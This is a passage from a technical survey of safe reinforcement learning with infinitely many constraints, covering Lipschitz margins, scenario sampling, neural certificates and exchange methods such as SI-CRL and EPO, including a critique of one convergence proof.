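Smoothness helps as much here as it did before. If the violation has curvature at most $\kappa$ and the grid covers the edges and corners of $Y$, a margin of $\tfrac12\kappa\delta^2$ is enough. With $\kappa=11$, the same margin of 0.1 requires a grid of 13 points on the interval and 324 on the square.

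### A margin that depends on the policy

The Lipschitz margin is wasteful because it is the same for every policy. Idling has zero cost at every index, so it needs no margin, yet it fails the tightened constraints on the coarsest grid.

A designer who can compute the costs over a whole region of $Y$ has a better option. Divide $Y$ into cells, one around each grid point, and give cell $i$ the cost

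$$\bar c_i(s,a)=\max_{y\in\text{cell }i}c_y(s,a),$$

together with the lowest limit found anywhere in the cell. For any $y$ in the cell, $c_y$ is no higher than $\bar c_i$ in every state and for every action, so $J_{c_y}(\pi)\le J_{\bar c_i}(\pi)\le u_y$. The result is still a CMDP with one constraint per cell, and it is never stricter than the Lipschitz version, since $\bar c_i$ exceeds $c_{y_i}$ by at most $L\delta$. In the tent example the cell containing the peak has a cost of 1 whatever the spacing, so every grid in the table gives exactly $p=0.6$.

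That success is largely due to having a single state. In the ship-routing task, the maximum applies at each step separately, so a ship crossing a cell counts at every step as if it were directly above the place where the limit applies. No single place is beneath the ship at every step, so the constraint becomes more conservative the longer the ship stays in the cell.

Both versions require knowing how the costs behave between the grid points. Estimating $L$ from the grid values may give no protection. With a spacing of 0.25, the tent's cost is 0.375 at the first two points and zero at the rest, so the steepest slope between neighbours is 1.5, while the true slope is 5. The estimated margin is about 0.19, which lowers the limit to about 0.41. This is still above 0.375, so the agent takes A every time and exceeds the real limit by 0.4, as it did without a margin.

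### Reaching a safe policy in finitely many steps

A margin is also useful in algorithms that build their list of constraints as they go. These solve a small problem, search $Y$ for the index with the worst violation, add it to the list and solve again. Turan and colleagues point out that the standard method of this kind may not produce a feasible point in any finite number of steps.

The problem from Seidel and Küfer, whose true solution has its binding constraint at $y=1/3$, shows why. Starting from the indices $-1$ and $1$, the search adds 0, then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, halving the interval around $1/3$ each time. Every index it adds is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so it never adds $1/3$ itself. The violation falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step but never reaches zero.

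Subtracting 0.01 from every limit on the list raises $x_2$ by 0.01 and leaves $x_1$ unchanged, so after $k$ additions the real violation is at most $4^{-k}-0.01$. This bound is negative after four additions, when the list has six indices. The solution then satisfies the constraint at every index in $[-1,1]$, and its objective value is about 0.01 worse than the optimum.

The same thing happens in general. At each index the search adds, the current solution exceeds the real limit, while all later solutions must stay below that limit by the margin. If the constraint function is continuous, each new solution must therefore differ from every earlier one by some minimum distance. A bounded region in finitely many dimensions has room for only finitely many such solutions, so the search stops. It ends either at a solution that is safe everywhere or by finding that the margin is too large for any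 solution to exist.

To choose the margin, Mitsos (2009) uses *sipres.gms*, a program for the GAMS modelling system. It starts with a margin of 1 and halves it when no solution satisfies the stricter constraints. It also halves the margin after finding a solution that is safe everywhere, to look for a better one. The program also solves a second problem without the margin. This problem is a relaxation, so no safe solution can be better than its optimum, and the program stops when the value of the best safe solution found is close to that optimum.

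On the tent, the first search adds the constraint at index 0.125, and no others are needed. A margin of 1 is infeasible. Halving it to 0.5 gives $p=0.1$, and halving it again to 0.25 gives $p=0.35$. After ten halvings, $p$ is within 0.001 of the optimum.

The procedure assumes continuous functions and a near-optimal solution that satisfies every constraint strictly, but it doesn't require convexity. In *Deterministic Global Optimization of Semi-Infinite Programs*, Mitsos reports a proof that it terminates. The search for violations is the demanding part, and the program won't run unless the user has one of four solvers capable of deterministic global optimisation. It accepts a solution as safe only if the solver's proven upper bound on the violation is zero or less, which is a stricter test than failing to find a violation.

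The full method appeared in *Optimization* in 2011. *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods* (2019) gives a counterexample to the part that bounds the optimum and supplies a fix. The part that produces safe solutions remains valid, so a user of the original version could trust that a solution was safe but might not learn how close it was to the best one.

For convex problems, Schmid and Poursanidis keep the list shorter by also dropping indices whose constraints have slack. Their algorithm reaches a safe solution within any chosen distance of the optimum, and the user's initial inputs determine how many times it has to reduce the margin. The theorem needs a strictly convex objective, but the reward in a CMDP is linear in the occupancy shares, so a designer would have to either add a small strictly convex term or keep every index. If the designer keeps every index, the argument from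 minimum distances is enough.

Convexity matters for the reward as well. Schmid and Poursanidis give an example where $x$ lies in $[-2,2]$ and the constraint function is $x^2-1$ when $x$ is between $-1$ and $1$, and zero elsewhere. Every $x$ satisfies the constraint, but any positive margin rules out every $x$ with $|x| \ge 1$. If the best $x$ is one of these, shrinking the margin does not recover the lost reward, which can be arbitrarily large.

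Training a neural-network policy is a non-convex problem, so a margin could in principle reduce the policy's performance far more than the linear bound suggests. The designer can restore the linear bound by training one network with little regard for safety margins and another that meets the constraints with room to spare, then choosing between them at random at the start of each run.

### Certificates checked on a grid of states

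Control researchers use the same margin to prove that a trained policy is safe. They index the constraints by state. A certificate is a function of the state that proves a property of the system if it satisfies a given inequality at every state, and software can check that inequality on a grid with a Lipschitz margin.

An early example in reinforcement learning is *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* by Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017). Their certificate is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall at every step. They required it to fall at each grid point by more than a Lipschitz constant times the grid resolution, which ensures that it also falls between grid points. As data improved their model of the dynamics, they could certify a larger region. They demonstrated the method on a simulated inverted pendulum.

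In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to neural-network policies in systems with random disturbances. They want to prove that the system reaches a goal without entering an unsafe region, with at least a given probability $\rho$. The certificate is a second neural network whose value is at most 1 at the start, at least $1/(1-\rho)$ in the unsafe region, and lower in expectation after each step. To enter the unsafe region, the value would have to rise by a factor of at least $1/(1-\rho)$ even though it falls in expectation, and this happens with probability at most $1-\rho$.

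This requirement makes the certificate steep. For $\rho=99.9999\%$, it has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, and a steeper function needs a larger margin or a finer grid. Badings and colleagues take the logarithm of the conditions, which reduces the rise to about 13.8. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants and refine the grid only where a failed check might succeed on a finer one. With these changes, they could consistently verify probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

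Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use fewer grid points by varying the spacing. A barrier function is negative inside a safe set and zero at its edge, and the check has to show that one step never takes the system out of the set. Deep inside the set, the function is well below zero, so a coarse grid is enough. In one of their tests, the permitted covering distance grows from about 0.003 near the edge to about 0.06 where the function equals $-1$. For a two-dimensional system with a neural-network controller, a uniform grid needed 2.1 to 2.8 million points. Varying the spacing reduced this to between 0.11 and 0.27 million, and the checks took 6 to 15 seconds on a laptop. However, Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimate the Lipschitz constant of the controlled system from sampled pairs of states. This estimate can be too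 low but never too high, so the result is weaker than a proof.

Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, computes guaranteed constants instead. The certificates are contraction metrics, measures of distance under which neighbouring trajectories move closer together, and the systems have no controller to train. After each round of training the metric, the software checks it on a grid and adds the worst points to the training data.

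This loop failed on a coarse grid of $121^2$ points. When the training target was a fixed margin, 19 of 20 runs stalled. The check required a larger margin than the target, so the training loss reached zero and the metric stopped improving before it could pass. When the target was instead the margin required by the last check, all 20 runs diverged. The computed bound on the slope rose by a factor of up to 9.9 million, and the margin it required outgrew the slack training achieved. With $2001^2$ points, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. A neural-network version needed $8001^2$ points, or 64 million, and succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, with a typical check taking 11.3 seconds.

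A CMDP with constraints indexed by location doesn't have this problem. There $L$ depends only on the cost functions and the limits, so retraining the policy leaves the margin unchanged. The margin can keep growing during training only when the slope in $y$ depends on what the algorithm is training, as it does for these certificates.

All of these grid sizes are for two dimensions. Assuming the ratio of slack to slope stays the same, Preciado extrapolates from about 250,000 points in two dimensions to 240 billion in four. However, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) puts the practical limit for uniform grids at six to eight state dimensions. The estimates probably differ because the certificates have different amounts of slack, and the number of points per axis grows in proportion to the slope divided by the slack.

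Recent work increasingly uses boxes instead of points. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses a linear program to fit a certificate at grid points with no margin, which produces only a candidate. A separate verifier then covers the relevant states with boxes, computes bounds that hold throughout each box, and splits any box whose bounds are inconclusive. This resembles the cell maximum in the tent example, except that the cells shrink only where necessary. Preciado rechecked three finished metrics this way. Each check needed between 47 and 121 boxes and took about a tenth of a second or less, compared with about 3 seconds on the grid. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with dimension in the worst case.

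Some designers can't compute a Lipschitz constant because they don't have a model of the system. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, fit a certificate at sampled states and acknowledge that this alone does not make it valid elsewhere. They assume that the fitted certificate breaks its conditions by at most some $e$ anywhere, and tighten the state constraint by $2e/(1-b)$ instead of using a Lipschitz margin. Here $b$, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly a known safe controller moves the system away from danger. With $b=0.5$ the margin is four times the error, and with $b=0.99$ it is 200 times the error. They note that the set of permitted states can then become empty, just as the coarsest grid in the tent example left no policy.

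### What random indices guarantee

The scenario approach needs neither a grid nor a Lipschitz constant. The designer draws $N$ indices independently from a probability distribution on $Y$ and solves the problem with only the corresponding constraints. Calafiore and Campi (2005) showed in *Uncertain Convex Programs* that the solution is then likely to satisfy most of the constraints that the designer did not draw.

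Their argument uses the fact that a convex problem with $d$ variables has at most $d$ constraints whose individual removal would improve the optimum. Suppose $N+1$ indices are drawn from the sampling distribution and one is set aside. The solution for the other $N$ can violate the constraint at that index only if it is one of these at most $d$ constraints. Since each index is equally likely to be the one set aside, this happens with probability at most $d/(N+1)$. The same bound applies to the average share of $Y$, measured by the sampling distribution, where the solution violates the constraint.

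Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replaced the average with a sharper statement. If $V$ is the share of constraints that the solution violates, then

$$\Pr(V>\epsilon)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}.$$

To keep this probability below $\beta$, it is enough to take

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+d\Big).$$

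The number of samples needed does not depend on the dimension of $Y$. A CMDP with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 occupancy shares, of which the flow equations leave 80 free. About 1,900 random indices then give 95% confidence that the policy violates at most 5% of the constraints, whether each index is a single number or a list of sixty numbers. A grid fine enough for a Lipschitz guarantee can need billions of points in six dimensions.

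The theorem requires each constraint to be convex in the decision variables. This holds when the variables are the occupancy shares of a CMDP with known transitions, but not when they are the parameters of a neural network. Without convexity, there may be no small limit on how many constraints affect the optimum, so the first step of the argument fails.

### Few violations can still be large ones

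The scenario guarantee bounds the fraction of constraints the policy violates, but by itself it does not bound the size of the violations. The tent example has one variable, so the formula reduces to $(1-\epsilon)^N$, and 59 uniform samples give 95% confidence that the policy violates at most 5% of the constraints. A policy that violates exactly 5% of them exceeds the limit by 0.086 at the peak.

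With a narrower tent, a policy can meet one guarantee without meeting the other. Suppose the cost still peaks at 1 but reaches zero only 0.02 away from the peak. An agent that always takes A breaks the limit on just 1.6% of the indices, so it meets the 5% guarantee whatever the samples are, but it still exceeds the limit by 0.4 at the peak. With 59 samples, there is a 39% chance that none falls in the range where A breaks the limit, in which case training produces this policy.

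Whether that is acceptable depends on what the index stands for. If the water conditions for an underwater drone vary at random from one dive to the next, and the designer samples from the same distribution, the share of violated constraints is the probability that the next dive meets conditions in which the policy's expected energy use is over budget. This is close to what the operator wants to limit. The share is less informative when the index stands for places in a bay, because the protected habitat may take up less than 5% of the water, and a policy that pollutes all of it can pass. Drawing more samples near the habitat would help if the designer knows in advance where the sensitive places are.

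To limit the size of the violation, the designer again needs the Lipschitz constant. In the original tent, keeping the violation to at most 0.05 means keeping $p$ to at most 0.65, which requires a sample where A costs at least $0.6/0.65\approx0.923$. Such a sample has to fall within about 0.0154 of the peak, which is 3.1% of the interval. The chance that $N$ uniform samples all miss this range is $0.969^N$, so 95% confidence takes 96 samples. An evenly spaced grid of about 34 points guarantees such a sample. Random points clump together and leave gaps. With 96 of them, the largest gap averages about 0.05, five times the spacing of an even grid of the same size.

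In higher dimensions the disadvantage grows. Suppose the violation can change by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of max-norm distance and reaches $v$ at some index of a $D$-dimensional unit cube. It is then positive throughout a region of volume at least $(v/\Lambda)^D$. If the policy violates at most a share $\epsilon$ of the cube, it follows that

$$v\le\Lambda\,\epsilon^{1/D}.$$

With $\Lambda=11$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the bound is 0.55 in one dimension and 6.7 in six, while the highest cumulative cost any policy could incur is 10. Reducing the bound to 0.1 in two dimensions requires $\epsilon=1/12{,}100$. By the simpler formula, that takes about 2 million samples for the CMDP with 20 states and 5 actions, compared with 3,025 grid points. Yao, Lin and Yang (2023), in *Deterministic and Stochastic Accelerated Gradient Method for Convex Semi-Infinite Optimization*, also say that the number of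 points needed for a tight approximation typically grows exponentially with the dimension of the index, whether the points are chosen or sampled.

### Sampling after training, and an early use

Random indices can also be used to test a finished policy, and this test doesn't require convexity. If the designer fixes the policy first and then draws fresh indices, a policy that violates more than 5% of the constraints has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 independent checks, however many parameters the network has. The indices used in training don't count, because the policy was fitted to them. Retraining after each failure also weakens the test, because each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Allowing for ten attempts raises the number of indices per test from 59 to 104.

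Mulagaleti and Del Prete use a bound of this kind for their barrier functions, but theirs is looser and would need 174 samples for the same statement. They then convert the share of bad states into the radius of the largest ball that could fit inside the bad region, and cover that radius with their Lipschitz margin. The number of samples again grows exponentially with the state dimension.

In sequential decision problems, constraint sampling is older than the scenario formula. De Farias and Van Roy (2004), in *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, studied a linear program that approximates the value of each state. Its only variables are a small number of adjustable weights, but it has one constraint for every pair of state and action, which can be far too many to list in a network of queues. These constraints keep the estimated values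 consistent with one another and don't enforce safety, but they pose the same computational difficulty.

De Farias and Van Roy showed that a sample of constraints can give nearly as good an approximation as the full set. The size of the sample depends on the number of weights, not the number of states. The result assumes that the sampling distribution draws states roughly as often as the optimal policy would visit them. Nobody knows that distribution before solving the problem, so the designer has to guess it, for example by running a reasonable policy and recording which states it visits.

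## Exchange methods: adding and dropping constraints during training

An exchange method builds its list of constraints during training. It finds the best policy for a short list, called the working set, then searches all of $Y$ for a constraint that this policy violates. If it finds one, it adds it to the working set and solves again. It can also drop constraints that no longer affect the policy, and this swapping gives the method its name.

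### The loop on two small problems

In the tent example, an exchange method can start with the single index $y=0.25$. Action A's cost there is 0.375, below the limit of 0.6, so the constraint has no effect and the agent always takes A ($p=1$). The method then finds the largest violation, 0.4, at the peak, $y=0.125$, and adds that index. With both constraints, the solution is $p=0.6$. The expected cost at $y=0.25$ falls to 0.225, well within the limit, so the method drops that index. It searches again, finds no violation anywhere, and stops with the exact optimum and one constraint. By comparison, the 21-point grid left a violation of 0.086.

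The rule for dropping constraints uses Lagrange multipliers. The multiplier $v(y)$ of a constraint is the rate at which the best reward would rise if the limit $u_y$ rose slightly. In the tent example it is 1 at the peak and 0 at $y=0.25$. The multiplier is always zero for a constraint with slack, and it can also be zero for a constraint that the policy meets exactly, if other constraints already limit the reward.

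The problem from Seidel and Küfer takes more rounds. It minimises $-x_1+\tfrac32x_2$ and has its binding constraint at $y=1/3$. In the table, the exchange method starts from the indices $-1$ and $1$ and uses a tolerance of $\eta=0.01$.

| Round | Working set | Solution $(x_1,x_2)$ | Objective | Worst index | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 1 | (0, −1) | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
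| 2 | 0, 0.5 | (0.25, 0) | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5 | (0.375, 0.125) | −0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.0156 |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.375 | (0.3125, 0.0938) | −0.1719 | 0.3125 | 0.0039 |

Adding each new index reduces the multiplier of an old one to zero, and the old constraint is dropped, so the working set returns to two constraints every round. Without dropping, it would end with six. The final objective is slightly better than the true optimum of $-0.1667$ because the working set, like a grid, still leaves constraints out.

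The objective also worsens in every round, rising by exactly the violation that the search has just found (1, then 0.25, then 0.0625), because the new constraint's multiplier is 1 each time. In any linear problem where the listed constraints are the only ones, the objective worsens by the new constraint's multiplier times the violation. The proofs below rely on this.

Flinth, de Gournay and Weiss (2019), in *On the linear convergence rates of exchange and continuous methods*, trace exchange methods to 1934. They say that adding only the worst violation at each step is nearly equivalent to the Remez algorithm from the same decade. The Remez algorithm finds the polynomial with the smallest maximum error over an interval, a problem that also has one constraint for every point, since the error must stay small across the whole interval. The usual version in semi-infinite programming is Blankenship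 and Falk's method, which Oustry and Cerulli (2025), in *Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles*, point out is the same as Kelley's cutting-plane method for convex problems. Blankenship and Falk's method never drops constraints, but Flinth and colleagues note that the literature also calls such methods "exchange" methods.

The search can add several indices per round. If a ship's route pollutes three separate patches of water, adding the worst point of each patch together saves two rounds of training. Flinth and colleagues analyse a rule that adds every local peak above the limit, for a signal-processing problem in which the peaks mark the positions of point sources. Under certain regularity conditions, the search eventually finds exactly one peak per source, after which the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round.

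### SI-CRL: known costs, estimated transitions

SI-CRL, which Zhang and colleagues renamed SI-CMBRL in 2024, applies the loop to a CMDP with finitely many states and actions and unknown transition probabilities. It learns from a fixed dataset of recorded transitions $(s,a,s')$. It computes the estimate $\hat P(s'|s,a)$ as the fraction of times in the dataset that taking action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$.

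Using $\hat P$ directly in the linear program can make a solvable problem look impossible. Suppose a machine's safest action causes damage with probability 0.10, and the limit on expected damage is also 0.10. If 12 of 100 recorded attempts caused damage, the estimate is 0.12 and no policy appears to meet the limit. SI-CRL therefore allows any transition law close enough to the estimate. For a 2% chance of error on this one probability, the permitted deviation is 0.16 after 100 attempts and 0.014 after 10,000. The true law lies in the resulting confidence set with high probability, and when it does, the program has a solution whenever the real problem has one.

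The program chooses a transition law from this set along with a policy, picking the pair that earns the most reward while meeting the constraints. This optimism is awkward for a safety method because, with only 100 attempts, the program may choose a law under which the machine's safest action never causes damage. The resulting policy meets every constraint under the chosen law, but its violations under the true law are small only if the dataset is large enough to make the confidence set small.

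Choosing both the policy and the transition law would normally make the problem nonlinear, because each expected cost would multiply one unknown by another. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a larger table of unknowns, $z(s,a,s')$, the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then moving to $s'$. If $d$ is the permitted deviation for that transition, the confidence set becomes a pair of linear inequalities:

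$$(\hat P-d)\sum_x z(s,a,x)\ \le\ z(s,a,s')\ \le\ (\hat P+d)\sum_x z(s,a,x).$$

With 20 states and 5 actions, the program now has 2,000 unknowns instead of 100.

SI-CRL starts with one index on its list. In each round, it solves this program, searches $Y$ for the index with the largest violation, and adds that index if the violation exceeds the tolerance $\eta$. It never drops an index. In their first version, from 2022, Zhang and colleagues set $\eta$ to zero and assumed an exact search. With zero tolerance, only the cap on the number of rounds would stop the algorithm on a problem like Seidel and Küfer's, where the violation never reaches zero. The later versions use a positive tolerance and allow an approximate search.

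With a positive tolerance $\eta$, the algorithm seems bound to halt even if no safe policy exists, although Zhang and colleagues warn that it may never do so. In each round before the loop ends, the solution meets the constraints already on the list but breaks the new one by more than $\eta$. The violation changes at a limited rate with $y$, so each new index must lie at least some fixed distance from every earlier one, and $Y$ can contain only finitely many such indices. Zhang and colleagues use this reasoning to bound the number of rounds, and it doesn't require a safe policy to exist. The loop must therefore end either with a solution within the tolerance or with a linear program that has no solution. The second outcome would prove that no policy is safe under any transition law in the confidence set.

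### How much data SI-CRL needs

Suppose the dataset contains $n_0$ transitions for each pair of state and action, and each pair has at most two possible next states. If $n_0$ is large enough and SI-CRL solves its program exactly, Zhang and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-2|S|^2|A|\beta$,

$$g_\pi(y)\le12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\beta)}{n_0(1-\gamma)^3}}\quad\text{for all }y\in Y,$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The policy's reward falls short of the optimum by at most twice this amount.

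The constants are large. With 20 states, 5 actions and $\gamma=0.9$, guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 180 million transitions per state-action pair, or 18 billion in total. Allowing a violation of up to 1, a tenth of the highest possible cumulative cost, reduces the total to about 180 million. These amounts are sufficient for the guarantee, but a real problem may need far fewer transitions.

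Without the restriction to two next states, a modified version of SI-CRL needs a total of about

$$\frac{|S|^2|A|^2}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

transitions, up to constants and logarithms, for errors of at most $\epsilon$. The modification first rewrites the problem so that every pair has at most two next states. If the data comes from a source that records some pairs less often than others, the requirement is $|S||A|/(\nu_{\min}\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$, where $\nu_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest pair that the source records. The two formulas agree when all pairs are equally common. A pair that makes up one transition in a million pushes the second one up sharply.

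None of these amounts depends on $Y$. The designer knows the costs $c_y$ and the limits $u_y$ exactly, so the data is needed only to estimate the transition probabilities. There are at most $|S|^2|A|$ of these, hence that factor in the failure probability. Once they all lie within their permitted deviations, the same bound applies to the expected total of any cost that stays between 0 and 1 at each step, so a continuum of such costs needs no more data than a single one.

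This would change if the costs also had to be estimated from data. For example, a port authority that used sensors to learn how a ship's exhaust spreads would need enough readings to estimate the pollution everywhere in the bay. Even with known costs, the saving is only in data, since SI-CRL's worst-case number of rounds still grows exponentially with the dimension of $Y$.

### EPO: the loop with a neural network

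Exchange policy optimisation (EPO), the algorithm that trained the crop-spraying aircraft, runs the loop with a neural-network policy. Each round begins with a search for an index whose violation exceeds $\eta$. The proof holds for any such index, so EPO doesn't have to solve the generally hard, non-convex problem of finding the worst one. EPO adds the index to the working set, trains the policy on the enlarged set and then drops every index whose multiplier is zero. It stops when the search finds no violation above $\eta$.

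EPO uses PPO-Lagrangian for the training step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning method that limits each policy update by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, 30% in EPO's experiments. In the Lagrangian version, PPO maximises the reward minus a weighted sum of the listed costs, where the cost at $y$ has weight $v(y)$. The algorithm raises this weight when the policy exceeds the limit at $y$ and lowers it, but never below zero, when the policy stays under the limit. If training converges, the weights settle at the multipliers.

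PPO also needs a critic, a network that predicts how much reward or cost will follow from each state. With a fixed list of constraints, the critic can have one output per constraint, but EPO's list keeps changing. Its cost critic therefore takes the index as an input, as $V(s,y)$. When a new index joins the list, the critic can already make a rough prediction from what it has learned about similar indices. Training fits the critic only at the listed indices, so it could be badly wrong elsewhere. For this reason, EPO's search adds up the costs along recorded runs instead of relying on the critic.

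### Three guarantees and how they arise

Under the premises of its theorems, EPO stops after at most

$$\frac{2L_\theta^2\,(J_{\max}-J^*)}{\mu\,\eta^2}$$

rounds, with a reward of at least $J^*$ and a worst violation of at most $\eta$. Here $J_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the reward of any policy, $L_\theta$ limits how fast an expected cost can change as the policy's parameters $\theta$ move, and $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the Lagrangian. The Lagrangian is the reward with its sign reversed plus each listed violation times its multiplier.

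The bound on the violation follows from the stopping rule, since EPO stops only when the search finds no violation above $\eta$. The reward guarantee holds because the final subproblem, like a grid problem, is a relaxation of the full problem. A designer who can't accept any violation can lower every constraint limit by $\eta$ before training, but this gives up some reward.

The number of rounds is bounded because each round lowers the reward by at least a fixed amount. In each round, the old policy exceeded the limit at the new index by more than $\eta$, and the retrained policy satisfies it. The cost at that index has therefore fallen by more than $\eta$, so the parameters have moved by at least $\eta/L_\theta$. The old policy was optimal for its list of constraints, which the new policy still satisfies. With curvature of at least $\mu$, moving a distance $D$ away from the optimum lowers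 the reward by at least $\tfrac12\mu D^2$. Each round therefore lowers the reward by at least $\mu\eta^2/(2L_\theta^2)$, and the total loss cannot exceed $J_{\max}-J^*$, which limits the number of rounds.

Unlike SI-CRL's bound, this one doesn't contain the dimension of $Y$, but it can still be extremely loose. If the reward in the tent example is $p-p^2/4$ instead of $p$, the curvature is 0.5, and the best reward is 0.75 without constraints and 0.51 with them. For $\eta=0.01$ the bound allows 9,600 rounds, although adding one constraint is enough.

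### Do the premises hold for a trained network?

The theorems require EPO to find the global optimum of every subproblem. In EPO's experiments, each subproblem gets five rounds of data collection, with 8,000 steps per batch, and training continues from the previous network. If the best safe route passes south of a habitat and training has settled on a northern route, it may never switch, and the final policy may earn less than $J^*$. The result on the number of rounds also fails, because its proof relies on the reward falling from one round to the next, and extra training can raise it.

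The safety guarantee holds even when optimisation is poor, because it depends only on the last search and not on how EPO reached the policy. However, it applies only if EPO stops because of that search's result, rather than because it reached the implementation's cap of 150 rounds in the ship task or 400 in the crop-spraying task. A policy returned at the cap has no guarantee until somebody checks it.

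Partial training also makes the dropping rule less reliable. After a few updates, an irrelevant constraint may still have a positive Lagrange multiplier, so EPO keeps it and wastes some computation. EPO may also drop a constraint that matters because its multiplier is zero. A later search can find that constraint again, so the mistake adds one or more rounds but doesn't by itself make the final policy unsafe.

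The assumption of positive curvature is harder to justify. When the unknowns are the occupancy shares of a CMDP, the Lagrangian is linear, so its curvature is zero and the bound is infinite. In neural networks, some parameter changes usually leave the policy unchanged. For example, if a hidden unit has no influence on the output, its incoming weights can take any value, so the curvature in those directions is zero. A small penalty on parameter size could supply some curvature, but it also changes the objective, and halving the guaranteed curvature doubles the bound.

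The proof also assumes that the policy moves only a short distance in each round, because it estimates the lost reward from the curvature at the old policy. The same proof shows that every move is at least $\eta/L_\theta$, which is compatible with short moves when $\eta$ is small. But a new constraint often forces a large change. In the tent example, $p$ falls from 1 to 0.6 in one round, and a ship may have to change sides. PPO's clipping doesn't prevent this, since it limits a single update and each round contains many. The proof wouldn't need short moves if the curvature were at least $\mu$ everywhere, but that is an even stronger assumption for a neural network.

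Finally, the guarantee assumes that the search never misses a violation above $\eta$. EPO searches successively finer grids with some local refinement, so it can miss a narrow peak. It also estimates costs from sampled runs. If every estimate is within 0.005 of the true cost, a policy that passes with $\eta=0.01$ could have a true violation as large as 0.015. A designer can allow for a known estimation error by lowering the tolerance, but this doesn't help if the search misses a peak.

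### A multiplier that may shrink to zero

The EPO paper also gives a more general proof that the algorithm stops, but this proof doesn't bound the number of rounds. It assumes that each subproblem has a unique optimum, that the parameters stay bounded, and that the curvature at each solution is at least zero, rather than strictly positive. A linear problem with unique solutions would qualify.

The proof is by contradiction. If EPO ran forever, the reward would fall in every round but never below $J^*$, so the loss per round would shrink towards zero, while the search would keep finding violations above $\eta$. For any small $\epsilon$, some late round would therefore have a loss below $\epsilon^3$. The proof then assumes, "without loss of generality", that the new constraint's multiplier in that round is at least $\epsilon$. In the linear case the loss equals the multiplier times the violation,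 so the violation must be below $\epsilon^3/\epsilon=\epsilon^2$. For small enough $\epsilon$, this contradicts the violation being above $\eta$.

That assumption loses generality. Each new multiplier is positive, but the premises don't stop the multipliers from shrinking towards zero over successive rounds. In the linear case they would have to shrink, because a loss below $\epsilon^3$ and a violation above $\eta$ together imply a multiplier below $\epsilon^3/\eta$, which is less than $\epsilon$ when $\epsilon^2<\eta$. The theorem may still be true, but this argument doesn't establish it because it assumes away the case it needs to rule out.

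The explicit bound on the number of rounds doesn't have this gap, because it is based on how far the parameters move and never divides by a multiplier. With strictly positive curvature, a small loss of reward means a small move, and a small move can't remove a violation larger than $\eta$. If the curvature is zero in some direction, the policy can move a long way in that direction while losing almost no reward, so the argument fails.

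The assumption of a unique optimum is also necessary. In the disc example, suppose the goal is to maximise $x_1$, with both variables also confined to $[-2,2]$ and only the constraint at angle zero, $x_1\le1$, in the working set. Every point with $x_1=1$ is optimal, and the solver might return the corner $(1,2)$. This point breaks the constraint at about 63 degrees by 1.24, so the method adds that constraint. The best value of $x_1$ is still 1, so the added constraint has a zero multiplier and the method drops it again. If the solver returned $(1,-2)$ while that constraint was in the working set, the same happens at $-63$ degrees, and the solver may then return $(1,2)$ again. The loop can continue forever, with a violation of 1.24 every time.

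Subtracting a tiny multiple of $x_2^2$ from the objective would remove the problem by making $(1,0)$ the only optimum. Neural networks have no equally easy fix. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes the parameters but not the policy, so the optimal parameters are almost never unique.

### What it costs to keep every constraint

When the curvature condition fails, the suggested remedy for EPO is to stop dropping constraints. Every later policy must then lie at least $\eta/L_\theta$ from all earlier ones, not just the last. If the parameters stay bounded, the loop must stop, for the same reason as the search with a margin. This argument doesn't need convexity, unique optima or multipliers, but training must still satisfy the listed constraints in every round. It also rules out the endless loop on the disc.

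If constraints are added but never dropped, the subproblems keep getting larger. After 100 additions, PPO-Lagrangian has to maintain at least 100 Lagrange multipliers and estimate 100 constraint values for each batch, even if only three of the constraints affect the policy. The algorithm also loses some of its advantage over a grid, since it may be enforcing many constraints that mattered only for earlier policies.

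Flinth and colleagues also note that as the indices cluster around the places that matter, the constraints become nearly identical, which leads to numerical errors. In Seidel and Küfer's problem, the two binding constraints at $a$ and $b$ determine the solution, and an error of $e$ in one of the limits shifts $x_1$ by $e/(2(b-a))$. This shift grows from $4e$ after four additions, when $b-a$ is 0.125, to $256e$ after ten. This amplification matters in reinforcement learning, where the costs come from noisy samples.

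Dropping constraints doesn't solve this problem, because it removes only the surplus and the two constraints that remain are the ones closest together. A more effective precaution is to stop early, with a tolerance well above the noise in the estimated costs, so that the algorithm never acts on differences between constraints that are too small to detect in the data.

Oustry and Cerulli analyze two options between keeping every constraint and dropping each one as soon as it becomes inactive. The first drops a constraint only after it has been inactive for several rounds, which would give EPO some protection against a multiplier that reaches zero by mistake. The second merges the whole list into a single constraint, an average weighted by the multipliers. Merging never excludes a safe policy, because a policy that is safe at every index also satisfies the average. The working set then needs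 only two constraints, the average and the one at the newest index, and the search still covers all of $Y$.

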